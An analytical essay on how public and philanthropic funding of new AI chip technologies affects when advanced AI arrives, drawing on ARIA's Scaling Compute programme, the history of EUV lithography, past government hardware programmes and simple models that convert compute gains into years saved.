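Computing probably has similar spillovers. Research on converters for photonic chips could also help electronic analog chips, so a funder has limited control over which technology it speeds up. Delays are a more serious problem for anyone hoping to change when advanced AI arrives. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Chips don't have to pass clinical trials, but a patented photonic component still needs much more work before a data centre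 can use it. Chip makers may also rely less on patents than drug companies do, which would make patent counts harder to interpret.

Moretti and colleagues studied private spending instead of patents, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. They looked at changes in national defence research budgets, because governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would distort a simple comparison of industries with more and less government money. Changes in defence research budgets tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. Some industries, such as aerospace, always receive a larger share of these budgets than others, so a national increase gives them more money regardless of their prospects.

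When government-funded research spending in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research spending rose by 5% to 6%. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, about $3.0 billion of defence research spending led to an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research spending, or 64 cents per public dollar. Private research spending also rose in the same industry in other countries. The gains in productivity were smaller. An increase in defence research spending equal to one percentage point of an industry's value added raised annual productivity growth from about 0.98% to 1.06%.

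The percentages do not transfer well to an industry where private spending far exceeds public spending. Suppose governments spend $100 million a year on AI chip research and companies spend $10 billion. If a 10% rise in public spending ($10 million) led to a 5% rise in private spending ($500 million), each public dollar would attract $50, which is hard to believe. The finding is still evidence that public research does not always displace private research, but expecting a small computing programme to match aerospace's 64 cents per dollar would require separate evidence.

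### More researchers for every doubling

The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 45 years, that means research effort grew by 6% to 7% a year.

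Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady exponential growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did and unsurprisingly needs more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it matters less for the date of advanced AI. Price-performance multiplies the other sources of AI progress, so the relevant measure is the number of doublings.

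Bloom and colleagues measured how much research effort each doubling in Moore's law took. That effort rose, but extra money could still bring a doubling forward. Whether it does depends on how much later the doubling would have come with slightly less effort, and no one has run that experiment. The rise in effort also implies that a programme with a fixed budget becomes a smaller part of a growing field. Fifty million dollars a year would have much less influence over conventional chips today than it would have had in 1975.

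The same budget could make more difference in a young field such as thermodynamic computing, which employs far fewer people than the conventional chip industry and may not have made its easiest improvements yet. But the field still has to catch up with conventional chips.

### An invented example

Suppose that developing a new kind of chip takes ten years in a field that spends $1 billion a year. A new programme adds $50 million a year, or 5%, and λ is 0.5. Development then takes

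10 / 1.05^0.5 = 9.76 years

and ends about three months sooner. The exponent β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops out because the field has to solve the same problems in both cases. All these figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of different assumptions about additionality.

| Assumption | Extra research | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| All of the money is additional | 5% | 2.9 months |
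| Half replaces money from other funders | 2.5% | 1.5 months |
| Each public dollar attracts 50 cents of private money | 7.5% | 4.3 months |
| The money only raises researchers' pay | 0% | none |
| The programme lasts one year | 5% for one year | 9 days |
| The field spends only $50 million a year at first | 100% | 35 months |

The size of the field matters more than anything else in the table. In the billion-dollar field, the programme spends about $490 million over its life, or roughly $170 million for each month gained. In the small field, it spends about $350 million, or $10 million for each month gained. A small field might have a lower λ if it cannot absorb so much money at once, and suddenly doubling a budget usually wastes some of the money. But a funder who wants to bring a result forward would probably still gain more time per dollar in the small field.

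### ARIA's Scaling Compute

ARIA backs high-risk, potentially high-reward research, and Scaling Compute was its first full programme. Suraj Bramhavar, the programme's director, made the original case for it in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023). He argued that cheaper AI hardware could come from imitating physical systems, which often combine memory with computation, tolerate noise and have no central clock. He suggested that physical devices might cheaply perform matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and random sampling in particular.

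ARIA expects each of its programmes to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", which is a test of additionality. Discussions with outside experts changed the plan in ways that helped it meet this test. Bramhavar learned that the vast majority of AI hardware research concerned inference (running trained models), so he turned the programme towards training. He also concluded that too little money went into software that simulates a whole computer, which researchers can use to see whether a better component would improve the whole system.

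ARIA's Scaling Compute programme opened in March 2024 with £42 million, out of about £800 million that ministers had promised ARIA, according to PublicTechnology's *Government R&D unit unveils £42m project to 'redefine' computing*. Data Center Dynamics put the budget at $53.5 million over four years. By October, ARIA had chosen 12 projects and raised the total to almost £50 million, an average of about £4 million each. Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024) reports that Fractile received £5 million for its analog arrays.

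Besides new processors, ARIA is funding two simulators, one by researchers at Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge and the other by Imec, a Belgian chip research centre. It is also funding work led by the University of Oxford on communication between the parts of an AI computer. Normal Computing (2024) said it would explore whether its thermodynamic chips for matrix inversion could help train large models.

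All 12 teams aim to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper, but ordinary hardware keeps improving too. If its price-performance rises 49% a year, it will take about 17 years to improve a thousandfold, but it will improve about fivefold during the four-year programme. Hardware that met the original target in 2028 would therefore still be about 200 times cheaper than conventional hardware of the same date.

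AI methods changed quickly as well. The first targets concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) describes two developments that made this focus look too narrow. OpenAI released models that improve their answers by reasoning at length, which shifted some of the demand for compute from pre-training to inference. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed how much training costs on existing chips could fall with better algorithms.

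Bramhavar asked the teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical measure such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because technical measures leave out too much of what decides whether anyone will buy a machine. ARIA kept the target and decided to pay another team to run current AI models on the latest commercial hardware, the programme's competition, and work out the costs and bottlenecks. The team was to publish its results every quarter. Bramhavar scheduled this work to run from May 2025 until the programme ends in autumn 2027.

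ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), published in September, reports on a programme that has moved closer to complete machines. ARIA has committed another £50 million to the Scaling Inference Lab, bringing its commitment to nearly £100 million. The lab is a shared test facility where developers can put new components into full racks of computers, run real AI workloads on them and compare them with commercial systems. In June, the government promised the lab at least £20 million more. The plan is to build a new experimental rack every six months so that developers do not wait years between trials.

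The first cluster of machines tests whether older and cheaper graphics processors can run models efficiently when each handles one stage of the work. The second combines different kinds of accelerators, and the third uses optical switches to route data between machines. These experiments are useful but less radical than the noise-based computers in the original thesis. ARIA reported no measured reduction in the cost of AI hardware.

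The lab also changes the argument that the programme funds work that would not otherwise happen. ARIA first chose training because so many others were already working on inference, but the lab now works mainly on inference. The better argument for the lab is that start-ups had no open facility for testing their hardware, because large firms run their own closed systems. A single start-up could hardly afford to build one, and a large chip maker has little reason to build one for its competitors.

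Without ARIA, the simulators, the public cost reports and the open test racks would probably have come much later, if at all. The case that ARIA sped up the start-ups' own chips is weaker, because investors were already backing inference hardware. A company such as Fractile might have raised the same £5 million elsewhere, perhaps after a delay. ARIA could find out more by using Howell's method of following narrowly rejected applicants. With only 12 winners the comparison would be rough, but it would show whether the rejected teams found other money, stopped work or moved to another field.

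### Schmidt Sciences and smaller markets

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports many of the same technologies for a different market. Its pilot programme, *Unconventional Compute*, covers photonic processors, grids of resistors and other devices that use physics to calculate. The programme also funds training methods and models designed for imprecise hardware whose behaviour drifts over time. It opened a call for proposals in 2026.

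Schmidt Sciences' stated aim is "not to compete with GPUs for rack space" (GPUs are the graphics processors that fill most AI data centres). It wants new hardware to outperform GPUs first in narrower uses, such as devices that have very little power or must respond almost instantly. A sensor that runs a small model for a year on one battery could succeed commercially without making it any cheaper to train a leading AI model.

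This makes an early effect on advanced AI less likely than under ARIA's plan. A later effect is possible, because sales in a small market can pay for better manufacturing until the technology is ready for larger machines. The training methods might also spread faster than the devices. If researchers learn to train large models on noisy hardware, every maker of analog chips could use the result.

How much the programme adds to what would have happened anyway probably depends on how it divides its money. Companies already sell low-power chips for cameras and phones, so a grant for another one might replace private investment. Few companies have a reason to develop training methods for hardware that hardly anyone owns, so a philanthropy could bring that work forward by years. The overlap with ARIA also matters because either funder might have supported some of the other's projects, though two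 programmes can also help each other by training specialists and sharing results.

### When one funder abstains

Some funders may decline to support new hardware because they fear it would bring dangerous AI sooner. Their refusal can delay a result only to the extent that others don't replace their money. In the hypothetical billion-dollar field, a funder who withdraws $50 million a year delays the chip by 2.9 months if nobody steps in, and by 1.4 months if others replace half of the money. If a funding round already has more investors than it needs, declining to join changes almost nothing except who owns the shares.

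Declining to fund research has the largest effect on neglected work, where it could delay a result by years. But neglected hardware is often far from commercial use, so a long delay to the hardware need not delay AI for long. For example, refusing to fund an early thermodynamic chip may slow the whole field of thermodynamic computing without delaying any AI milestone in the next decade.

Other funders can also change the work when they take it over. The NBER overview describes research by Howell and others on how cuts in federal funding affected university researchers in the United States. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. They also published less, especially basic research. These changes came partly from a move to private funders, who more often keep the results for themselves. A public funder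 that stays out of hardware research could therefore leave a few companies in control of more of it, without slowing it much.

If one government withholds research funding, rival countries will not necessarily make up the difference. Moretti and colleagues found that private research in one country rises when another country's government spends more on research, so withholding funding might reduce research abroad as well as at home. Their data do not show how a rival government would respond to a deliberate withdrawal, and it might well spend more to take advantage. A funder acting alone cannot prevent that, which is why advocates of slowing hardware progress usually favor coordinated restraint.

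## From prototype to data centre: delays and past programmes

A grant that brings a laboratory result forward by three months affects AI only if somebody turns the result into machines and puts them in data centres. That can take a decade or more, and ordinary chips keep improving in the meantime. Governments have paid for new kinds of AI hardware since the early 1980s, so there is a record of what this funding produced.

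### The steps from device to data centre

Hardware that needs a new material takes longest. Engineers have to make the material uniform across a silicon wafer, show that devices made from it survive years of use, and add it to a production line without contaminating other chips. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) estimates that new materials take 10 to 20 years. She estimates that a new chip using existing technology takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. Much of that time goes into checking the design, because a factory needs months to return a finished chip and a serious error means having it made again.

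For a new kind of component, designers also lack the models a factory usually supplies to predict how each part will behave. They have to build test chips, measure them and write the models themselves. Another concern is yield, the share of chips that work. An optical array of 1,000 by 1,000 contains a million modulators. If one modulator in a million fails, about 37% of the arrays will be perfect. If one in 100,000 fails, only about one array in 22,000 will be. The maker then needs a better process or a design that tolerates faults. It helps that neural networks can still work with some errors.

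Engineers next have to connect the chip to memory, power and cooling. Photonic chips also need lasers and optical fibres, often aligned to within about a micrometre, and their components drift as the digital chips beside them heat up. Meanwhile, programmers write fast versions of the operations that customers use most, and a compiler to translate neural networks into instructions for the chip. Epoch AI warns that actual performance per dollar can differ substantially from what the specification sheet suggests, partly because of software, memory bandwidth and the design of the whole rack.

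Customers add to the delay. A cloud company will want to test a new accelerator on its own models before it orders thousands, and it needs some assurance that a start-up will still exist in five years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and its owner has to plan power and cooling long before the machines arrive. Some of these steps can overlap. At a rough guess, a chip that existing factories can make takes four to seven years to go from a good prototype to large sales, while a device that needs new materials could take twenty.

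### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

One of the best-documented delays concerns the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which is used to make chips. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines.

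*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows EUV lithography from American research in 1981 to the first products in 2019, 38 years later. Expert opinion was a poor guide for much of that time. In 1986, reviewers for the US government gave a Bell Laboratories proposal an extremely negative review and wrote that features a tenth of a micrometre wide "would never be needed" in silicon chips. In 1997, an American industry group ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM and Canon worked on X-rays and Nikon on electrons, but all three gave up. A funder who backed the 1997 favourite would have paid for a technology that never reached mass production.

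Government and industry both funded the work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an advanced lithography programme from 1991 to 2005 and estimated that it had spent $1 billion. Intel approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. When the Department of Energy stopped funding its national EUV programme in the mid-1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the same government laboratories. The loss of the department's funding caused little visible delay, but only because a rich customer wanted the technology badly enough to pay for it.

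The industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography programme, once gave 2006 as the date for volume production. He admits in *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the project, that it came 13 years later (Hofman, 2022). ASML shipped prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. Phones containing EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019.

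The light source caused much of the delay. It fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, creating a plasma that emits EUV light. A machine needs 250 watts of this light to process 125 wafers an hour, and for years the source fell far short of its promised power. This made the machines slow, and so EUV was too expensive to use. Chip makers also needed one or two product generations to adapt their masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software.

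Chips kept improving during those 13 years. Manufacturers continued to use the older method, deep ultraviolet light, and got finer patterns by printing a layer in several passes. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with this method and nine with EUV. The extra steps are slow and costly, but Nvidia's A100, a 2020 data-centre chip on which developers trained many leading AI models, came from a 7-nanometre production line that did not use EUV. The delay to EUV therefore delayed AI by much less than 13 years. Progress with the older method also made EUV less urgent and probably added to its delay.

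### Paying to speed up EUV

In 2012, ASML's three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, put money into ASML explicitly to get new chipmaking technology into use sooner. Intel (2012) said its contribution would help speed up the introduction of EUV and larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers "by as much as two years".

VerWey reports commitments of $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion from each of the other two as funding for EUV, but most of the money bought ASML shares. ASML's final account of the deal (ASML, 2012) lists €3.85 billion for shares and €1.38 billion for research over five years. The share money went to ASML's existing shareholders. Intel promised €829 million of the research funding. The original announcement (ASML, 2012) assigned €553 million of that to the larger wafers, which the industry later dropped, and only €277 million to EUV.

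The EUV portion was also for machines beyond the generation ASML was then struggling to finish. The first products made with EUV appeared seven years after the deal. They might have appeared later without the deal, but there is no comparable company to check this against, and Intel's two-year figure was a goal rather than a measured result.

The next generation of EUV machines, whose optics accept light from a wider range of angles, arrived much more smoothly. In 2022, Hofman expected mass production with them in 2025. Intel installed the first commercial machine in 2024, and ASML (2026) announced in September 2026 that Intel was using them for some layers of a processor in volume production. This generation could rely on existing suppliers, factories and customers. The first generation, for which these took decades to build up, is a closer comparison for a new computing paradigm.

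### Why a tenfold lead can disappear

New hardware has to beat the chips on sale when it reaches the market, and those will be better than today's. If ordinary chips double in price-performance every d years and the new device takes t years to reach the market, then

lead at launch = lead today / 2^(t/d)

A device that delivers ten times as much computation per dollar as today's chips could lose its lead if it takes eight years to reach customers. If the price-performance of ordinary chips doubles every 2.5 years, an older estimate, they improve 9.2-fold in that time and the device launches with about 1.1 times their price-performance. Epoch AI's current estimate of the doubling time is 1.7 years. At that rate ordinary chips improve 26-fold, and the device launches with only 0.4 times their price-performance. Across Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years,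 this ratio ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, so the device would still be worse value than ordinary chips.

| Years to market | Improvement in ordinary chips | A 10× lead becomes | A 100× lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3× | 4.4× | 44× |
| 4 | 5.1× | 2.0× | 20× |
| 8 | 26× | 0.4× | 3.8× |
| 15 | 450× | 0.02× | 0.2× |

Each year of delay removes about a third of the remaining lead. A tenfold lead equals 5.6 years of ordinary progress, and a hundredfold lead equals 11.3 years. After an eight-year delay, a device that started with a tenfold lead would be 2.4 years behind, and one that started with a hundredfold lead would be 3.3 years ahead.

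Neurophos, with systems planned for 2028, is a less extreme case. If the energy efficiency of graphics processors keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the tenfold lead it is aiming for will shrink to about sixfold by 2028. If the systems slip to 2032, the lead will be about twofold. ARIA's plan to keep measuring the latest commercial machines is a sensible response to the same problem.

The 1.7-year doubling time comes from only 12 quarters of data, and extending it for 15 years is risky. At the 6% annual pace that Epoch AI found up to mid-2024, a tenfold lead would still be 6.3-fold after eight years. The calculation also assumes the new device does not improve. Its designers will probably improve it, and its memory and converters may benefit from the same factory advances as ordinary chips.

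Nvidia earns high margins, so it could respond to a serious rival by cutting prices. That would quickly raise the performance per dollar the rival has to beat, but buyers would get more compute for their money. Funding a new chip could therefore make AI cheaper even if the chip sold badly.

Specialised chips once faced the same difficulty competing with general-purpose processors, whose performance per dollar rose about 48% a year between 2000 and 2004. Few companies thought it worth spending millions on a specialised chip that general-purpose ones would soon overtake. After 2008, the annual gain fell below 10%, and specialised chips became a better investment. AI accelerators benefited from that slowdown. They now improve at 49% a year, so competing technologies are in roughly the position that specialised chips were in around 2000.

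### The hardware lottery

A challenger must also contend with algorithms that were developed on its competitor's chips. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it may be no better than the alternatives. Her historical example is deep learning. Researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations mostly one after another, which made large networks very slow. Neural networks looked like a weak idea for decades, partly because no affordable machine could run large ones fast enough to show what they could do.

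Neural networks began to succeed once they ran on graphics processors, and hardware then started to influence which algorithms researchers chose. These chips are best at large, regular matrix multiplications. Researchers favoured networks made of such operations because they could train bigger versions and get results sooner. Chip makers responded by adding circuits that did little except multiply matrices. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architecture, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe this as a feedback loop in which the algorithms that suit existing hardware dominate, and companies then build more specialised chips for them.

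Hooker's example of an idea held back by this loop is the capsule network, which groups artificial neurons into small bundles that represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. The calculations run reasonably well on a general-purpose processor but very badly on AI accelerators. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, but a researcher who gets poor results from small, slow experiments cannot easily tell whether the idea is bad or the hardware doesn't suit it.

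*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) notes that the Transformer's good fit with graphics processors makes its popularity weaker evidence of its merit, but doesn't prove that other designs were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on what existing machines do well. It also says this concentration may hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

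Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also set out the case for a single standard. If everyone improves the same kind of machine, the gains add up, and researchers can compare ideas on equal terms. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that methods which make good use of more compute win in the long run, and on that view matrix multiplication won on merit. The opposing argument is that some algorithmic advances match decades of hardware progress. One method for finding the nearest points in a large data set gave a speed-up similar to the 30,000-fold gain from Moore's law between the 1980s and 2020. Researchers who test only what runs well on current chips could miss an advance of that size.

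The hardware lottery makes it even harder to bring chips that need different algorithms, such as spiking or thermodynamic chips, into data centres, because few researchers will develop algorithms for machines they cannot buy, and few investors will fund machines without proven algorithms. The new algorithms may also be less efficient. If one needs five times as many operations as a Transformer to match its performance, a tenfold hardware advantage per operation shrinks to twofold.

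The conventional systems that a new computing paradigm competes with also improve faster. If better methods for conventional networks triple efficiency every year while the chips improve 49%, the combined baseline rises about 4.5-fold a year. A tenfold lead would last only 18 months unless the new system could use many of the same methods. Photonic and analog chips avoid most of this problem because they also multiply matrices. For other new designs, it makes sense to fund the algorithms first and test them in simulation on graphics processors. Simulating a thermodynamic chip is slow, but it can show whether a training method is worth building hardware for.

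### What governments bought

Four large programmes tried to build new machines for AI or brain simulation. The sums for the two 1980s programmes, one run by DARPA and one by Japan, are not adjusted for inflation. The Human Brain Project spent only part of its budget on hardware.

| Programme | Years | Cost | Aim | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | Over $400 million | Computers that reason with logic | Parallel machines with up to 512 processors |
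| Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Connection Machine, Warp |
| SyNAPSE, DARPA | From 2008 to the mid-2010s | Over $100 million | Chips with brain-like scale and efficiency | IBM's TrueNorth |
| Human Brain Project, EU | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Brain simulation and research tools | SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS |

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to overtake American computing. Its engineers built machines for logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The machines worked, and the project trained many researchers. But ordinary workstations became as fast as the specialised hardware, and AI researchers were turning from hand-written rules to programs that learned from data, so the project's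 choices of hardware and AI method both failed. In 1992, the government offered the software for free.

The project probably had a larger effect abroad, where it alarmed other governments. Within two years, the United States had begun Strategic Computing, Britain had begun its Alvey programme and the European Community was preparing ESPRIT. DARPA alone eventually spent more than twice as much as Japan. The episode shows how a funder can speed up a field by alarming its rivals, although those governments might have paid for some of the work anyway.

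DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed to demonstrate a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA planned to combine advances in chips, computer design and AI software in these applications. It did not manage to, and it cut back the AI work in the late 1980s. The programme also helped pay for the Connection Machine, a computer designed for AI with up to 65,536 simple processors. Most buyers used it for science, and Thinking Machines, which sold it, went bankrupt in 1994.

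Warp, a less famous machine from Carnegie Mellon University, came closer to modern AI. It passed numbers through a row of processors in a steady rhythm, an arrangement called a systolic array. In the late 1980s, researchers used it to train neural networks, including one that steered a van. Google's TPU, which entered its data centres in 2015, also contains a systolic array. It would be a stretch to say that Warp made the TPU arrive sooner, since systolic arrays were older than Warp and the two machines were a quarter of a century apart. But in funding Warp, DARPA had paid for hardware that suited neural networks at a time when it was mainly interested in other kinds of AI.

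SyNAPSE produced TrueNorth, a chip IBM unveiled in 2014 that had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts, less than a small torch. But it could only run networks that researchers had trained on other machines and adapted to its spikes, and it arrived two years after graphics processors had become the standard tool for deep learning. The same IBM group's 2023 chip, NorthPole, kept memory beside the processors but dropped the spikes. It classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology. SyNAPSE may therefore have contributed to better digital chips, although that was not its purpose.

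The Human Brain Project's two neuromorphic machines had begun under earlier grants, so the EU money mostly expanded them. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, reached a million small processors in 2018. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, imitates neurons with analog circuits that run at least a thousand times faster than real neurons. Both are useful to neuroscientists simulating networks of spiking neurons. Neither became a machine for training leading AI models, and the project did not achieve its early goal of simulating a whole human brain within ten years.

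None of the four programmes visibly brought advanced AI forward through the hardware it set out to build. Their more lasting results were trained people, reusable design ideas and, in Japan's case, a response from competitors. A funder who wants to change when advanced AI arrives should count these side effects, although they are hard to predict and can benefit a different technology.

### Graphics processors

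The hardware that made deep learning practical was developed for computer graphics, not AI. Public money helped at the start. Around 1980, DARPA supported the Stanford research behind the Geometry Engine, an early graphics chip. From the 1990s, sales of computers and consoles for games paid for most of the development. To draw a scene, a chip repeats the same small calculation for millions of points and pixels, so designers gave it many simple processors that worked at once. Neural networks happen to need the same kind of parallel arithmetic.

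At first, programmers had to write scientific calculations as drawing commands. Nvidia made this much easier in 2007 with CUDA, software that let programmers use its chips almost like ordinary computers. In 2009, researchers at Stanford trained some neural networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on a conventional one. Three years later, a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators had trained it in under a week on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each when new.

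In 2012, Google trained another large network on video stills, using 16,000 conventional processor cores. The next year, a Stanford-led team trained one of similar size on three computers with graphics processors. A university group could now afford experiments that had required a large company's data centre.

This route avoided most of the difficulties that made the public programmes fail. Gamers bought each new generation of graphics processors, which kept the chips improving, while specialised AI machines had to keep up with competing hardware that was also improving. Factories already made graphics processors by the million. SIGARCH's contributors credit Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with adding generality to a chip that was already selling instead of building a new machine from scratch. Schmidt Sciences' plan to begin in narrower markets follows a similar logic, though the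 market for battery-powered sensors may be too small or too different to finance a data-centre chip.

### What the cases can show

Four programmes and one success are too few to give a failure rate, and they do not show that governments fail and markets succeed. The public programmes in the table are famous partly because they disappointed people, while graphics processors are famous because they won. Many private attempts at special-purpose computers also failed. EUV depended on both sectors, since public laboratories did much of the early work and customers and ASML paid for most of what followed.

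No one can observe the 2010s without gaming chips either, but the speed advantage of graphics processors offers a starting point for a rough estimate of the delay. If conventional processors had doubled in price-performance every two years, they would have needed about 12 years to close a 70-fold gap. But the 70-fold figure may be far too high. In 2010, Intel engineers compared the two kinds of processor on a range of parallel tasks and found an average gap of only 2.5 times once programmers had optimised the code for both. Conventional processors would have closed that gap in less than three years. Intel sold conventional processors, so it had a reason to prefer the smaller number, but comparing optimised code on both is the fairer test.

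Both estimates could be too short, because conventional processors were improving more slowly than that by 2010. They could also be too long, because large companies could have spent more on computing, as Google did with its 16,000 cores, or designed specialised chips. Google designed its first TPU and put it into service about 15 months after deciding it needed one. But it made that decision after deep learning had succeeded, largely on graphics processors. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of a few months or several decades.

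Earlier graphics processors would not necessarily have brought deep learning forward by the same amount. AlexNet also depended on a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that had existed for only about two years. If a funder had paid in 1998 for a chip as good as the one from 2010, researchers might have had too little data to show what it could do.

Independent work by other teams gives a better clue to what would have happened without a particular funder. Researchers in Japan and at Bell Laboratories were working on EUV by 1986, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory followed by 1988, and a Dutch group projected its first EUV images in 1990. If any one of these groups had lost its funding, the others would probably have reached the same results within a few years. In 2011, Nikon gave up its EUV programme, leaving ASML as the only developer. If ASML had stopped then, another company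 would have needed years to rebuild its knowledge and supply network, so when EUV arrived depended far more on one developer's funding than it had in the 1980s.

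## How much sooner AI arrives when computation gets cheaper

Suppose a new kind of chip reaches data centres and delivers ten times as much computation per dollar as the ordinary chips then on sale. AI developers' compute was already growing about fivefold a year, so the new chip gives them a tenfold increase less than a year and a half sooner than they would have had it anyway.

### Converting a gain into years

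If compute grows g-fold a year, it grows g^t-fold in t years. A one-time k-fold gain therefore puts developers where they would otherwise have been s years later, where g^s = k. Taking logarithms gives

s = ln k / ln g

For a tenfold gain at fivefold growth, this is 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years.

| One-time gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute grows 1.49× a year |
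|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.4 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 100× | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000× | 4.3 years | 10.0 years | 17.3 years |

The thousandfold cut in the cost of computation that ARIA's teams are aiming for would bring advanced AI forward by little more than four years at today's pace, even if ordinary chips did not improve in the meantime. Each further tenfold cut would add 1.4 years.

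The same gain saves more time when ordinary growth is slow, because developers would otherwise wait longer for it. Today's growth in compute comes mostly from spending, which cannot rise 3.5-fold a year for long. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would save nearly six years. A new computing paradigm that arrived after the spending boom could therefore save about four times as much time as an equally good one that arrived during it.

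A new paradigm might also improve faster than digital chips after its launch. If it raised the growth of price-performance from 1.49-fold to twofold a year while spending still grew 3.5-fold, total compute would grow sevenfold a year instead of 5.2-fold. A milestone ten years away would then arrive after about eight and a half years. Faster improvement would take about a decade to save roughly as much time as a single tenfold jump in price-performance saves at once. If spending were flat, the same improvement would bring a milestone ten years away forward by more than four years.

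### The window in which an earlier gain matters

A funder can usually affect only how soon a technology arrives, not whether it ever does. In this example, a technology brings a tenfold gain in 2033 with extra funding or in 2036 without it, and compute grows fivefold a year throughout. Each milestone's due date in the table is when AI would reach it if the gain never came. Dates are in decimal years, so 2033.6 is a little over halfway through 2033.

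| Due date without any gain | Arrival if the gain comes in 2033 | Arrival if the gain comes in 2036 | Effect of the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | none |
| 2034 | 2033 | 2034 | 1.0 years |
| 2035 | 2033.6 | 2035 | 1.4 years |
| 2037 | 2035.6 | 2036 | 0.4 years |
| 2040 | 2038.6 | 2038.6 | none |

Funding that brings the new hardware forward from 2036 to 2033 affects only milestones due between 2033 and about mid-2037. AI reaches the 2030 milestone before the hardware exists in either case. The 2035 milestone arrives 1.4 years early if the hardware comes in 2033, but not if it comes in 2036. The 2040 milestone arrives 1.4 years early in either case, because developers have the hardware by then.

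In general, bringing a gain forward by d years can move a milestone by at most the smaller of s and d, and only if the milestone is due within the s + d years after the earlier gain arrives. A larger gain increases s and so lengthens that period, but it does not raise the limit set by d. In the invented example of a billion-dollar research field, an extra $50 million a year brought a new chip forward by 2.9 months. Even if that chip were a thousand times better than its competitors, the programme could not move any milestone by more than 2.9 months, though it could move milestones due over a longer period.

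Nobody knows when a milestone is due, so the funder also has to allow for the chance of missing the window. If the milestone is equally likely to fall due at any time in the window, with probability p for each year, the expected shift is

p × s × d

With a 5% chance for each year, bringing a tenfold gain forward by three years makes AI's expected arrival date about two and a half months earlier. Bringing the gain forward by 2.9 months, as the billion-dollar field did, would make that date six days earlier and cost about $490 million. Both results assume that the research succeeds and that data centres buy the chip.

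### What the formula leaves out

The factor k must measure the new hardware's advantage over the ordinary chips on sale when it arrives, which may be far smaller than its advantage over today's chips. Developers also can't replace all their machines at once. If their compute grows fivefold a year, four-fifths of what they own at the end of a year is new. Switching every purchase that year to hardware ten times as good would therefore give them about 8.2 times the compute they would otherwise have had. With twofold growth, they would have only 5.5 times as much. Limited factory capacity would probably slow the switch further.

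Developers also need time to learn how to use a sudden increase in compute. When METR asked forecasters about effective compute, it defined the term by allowing a team about three months to adapt older algorithms to more compute. Moving to an unfamiliar kind of chip would surely take longer.

Cheaper compute could also persuade developers to spend more on it, which would add to the gain. But if developers are short of electricity rather than money, a chip that is cheaper to buy but uses just as much power would help them less than would be expected from its price.

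The result depends most on what is assumed about algorithms. In the formula, a milestone needs a fixed amount of compute, but better algorithms keep reducing that amount. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year whatever happens to hardware, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold hardware gain brings the milestone forward by 0.85 years instead of 1.4. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same hardware gain brings it forward by 0.6 years.

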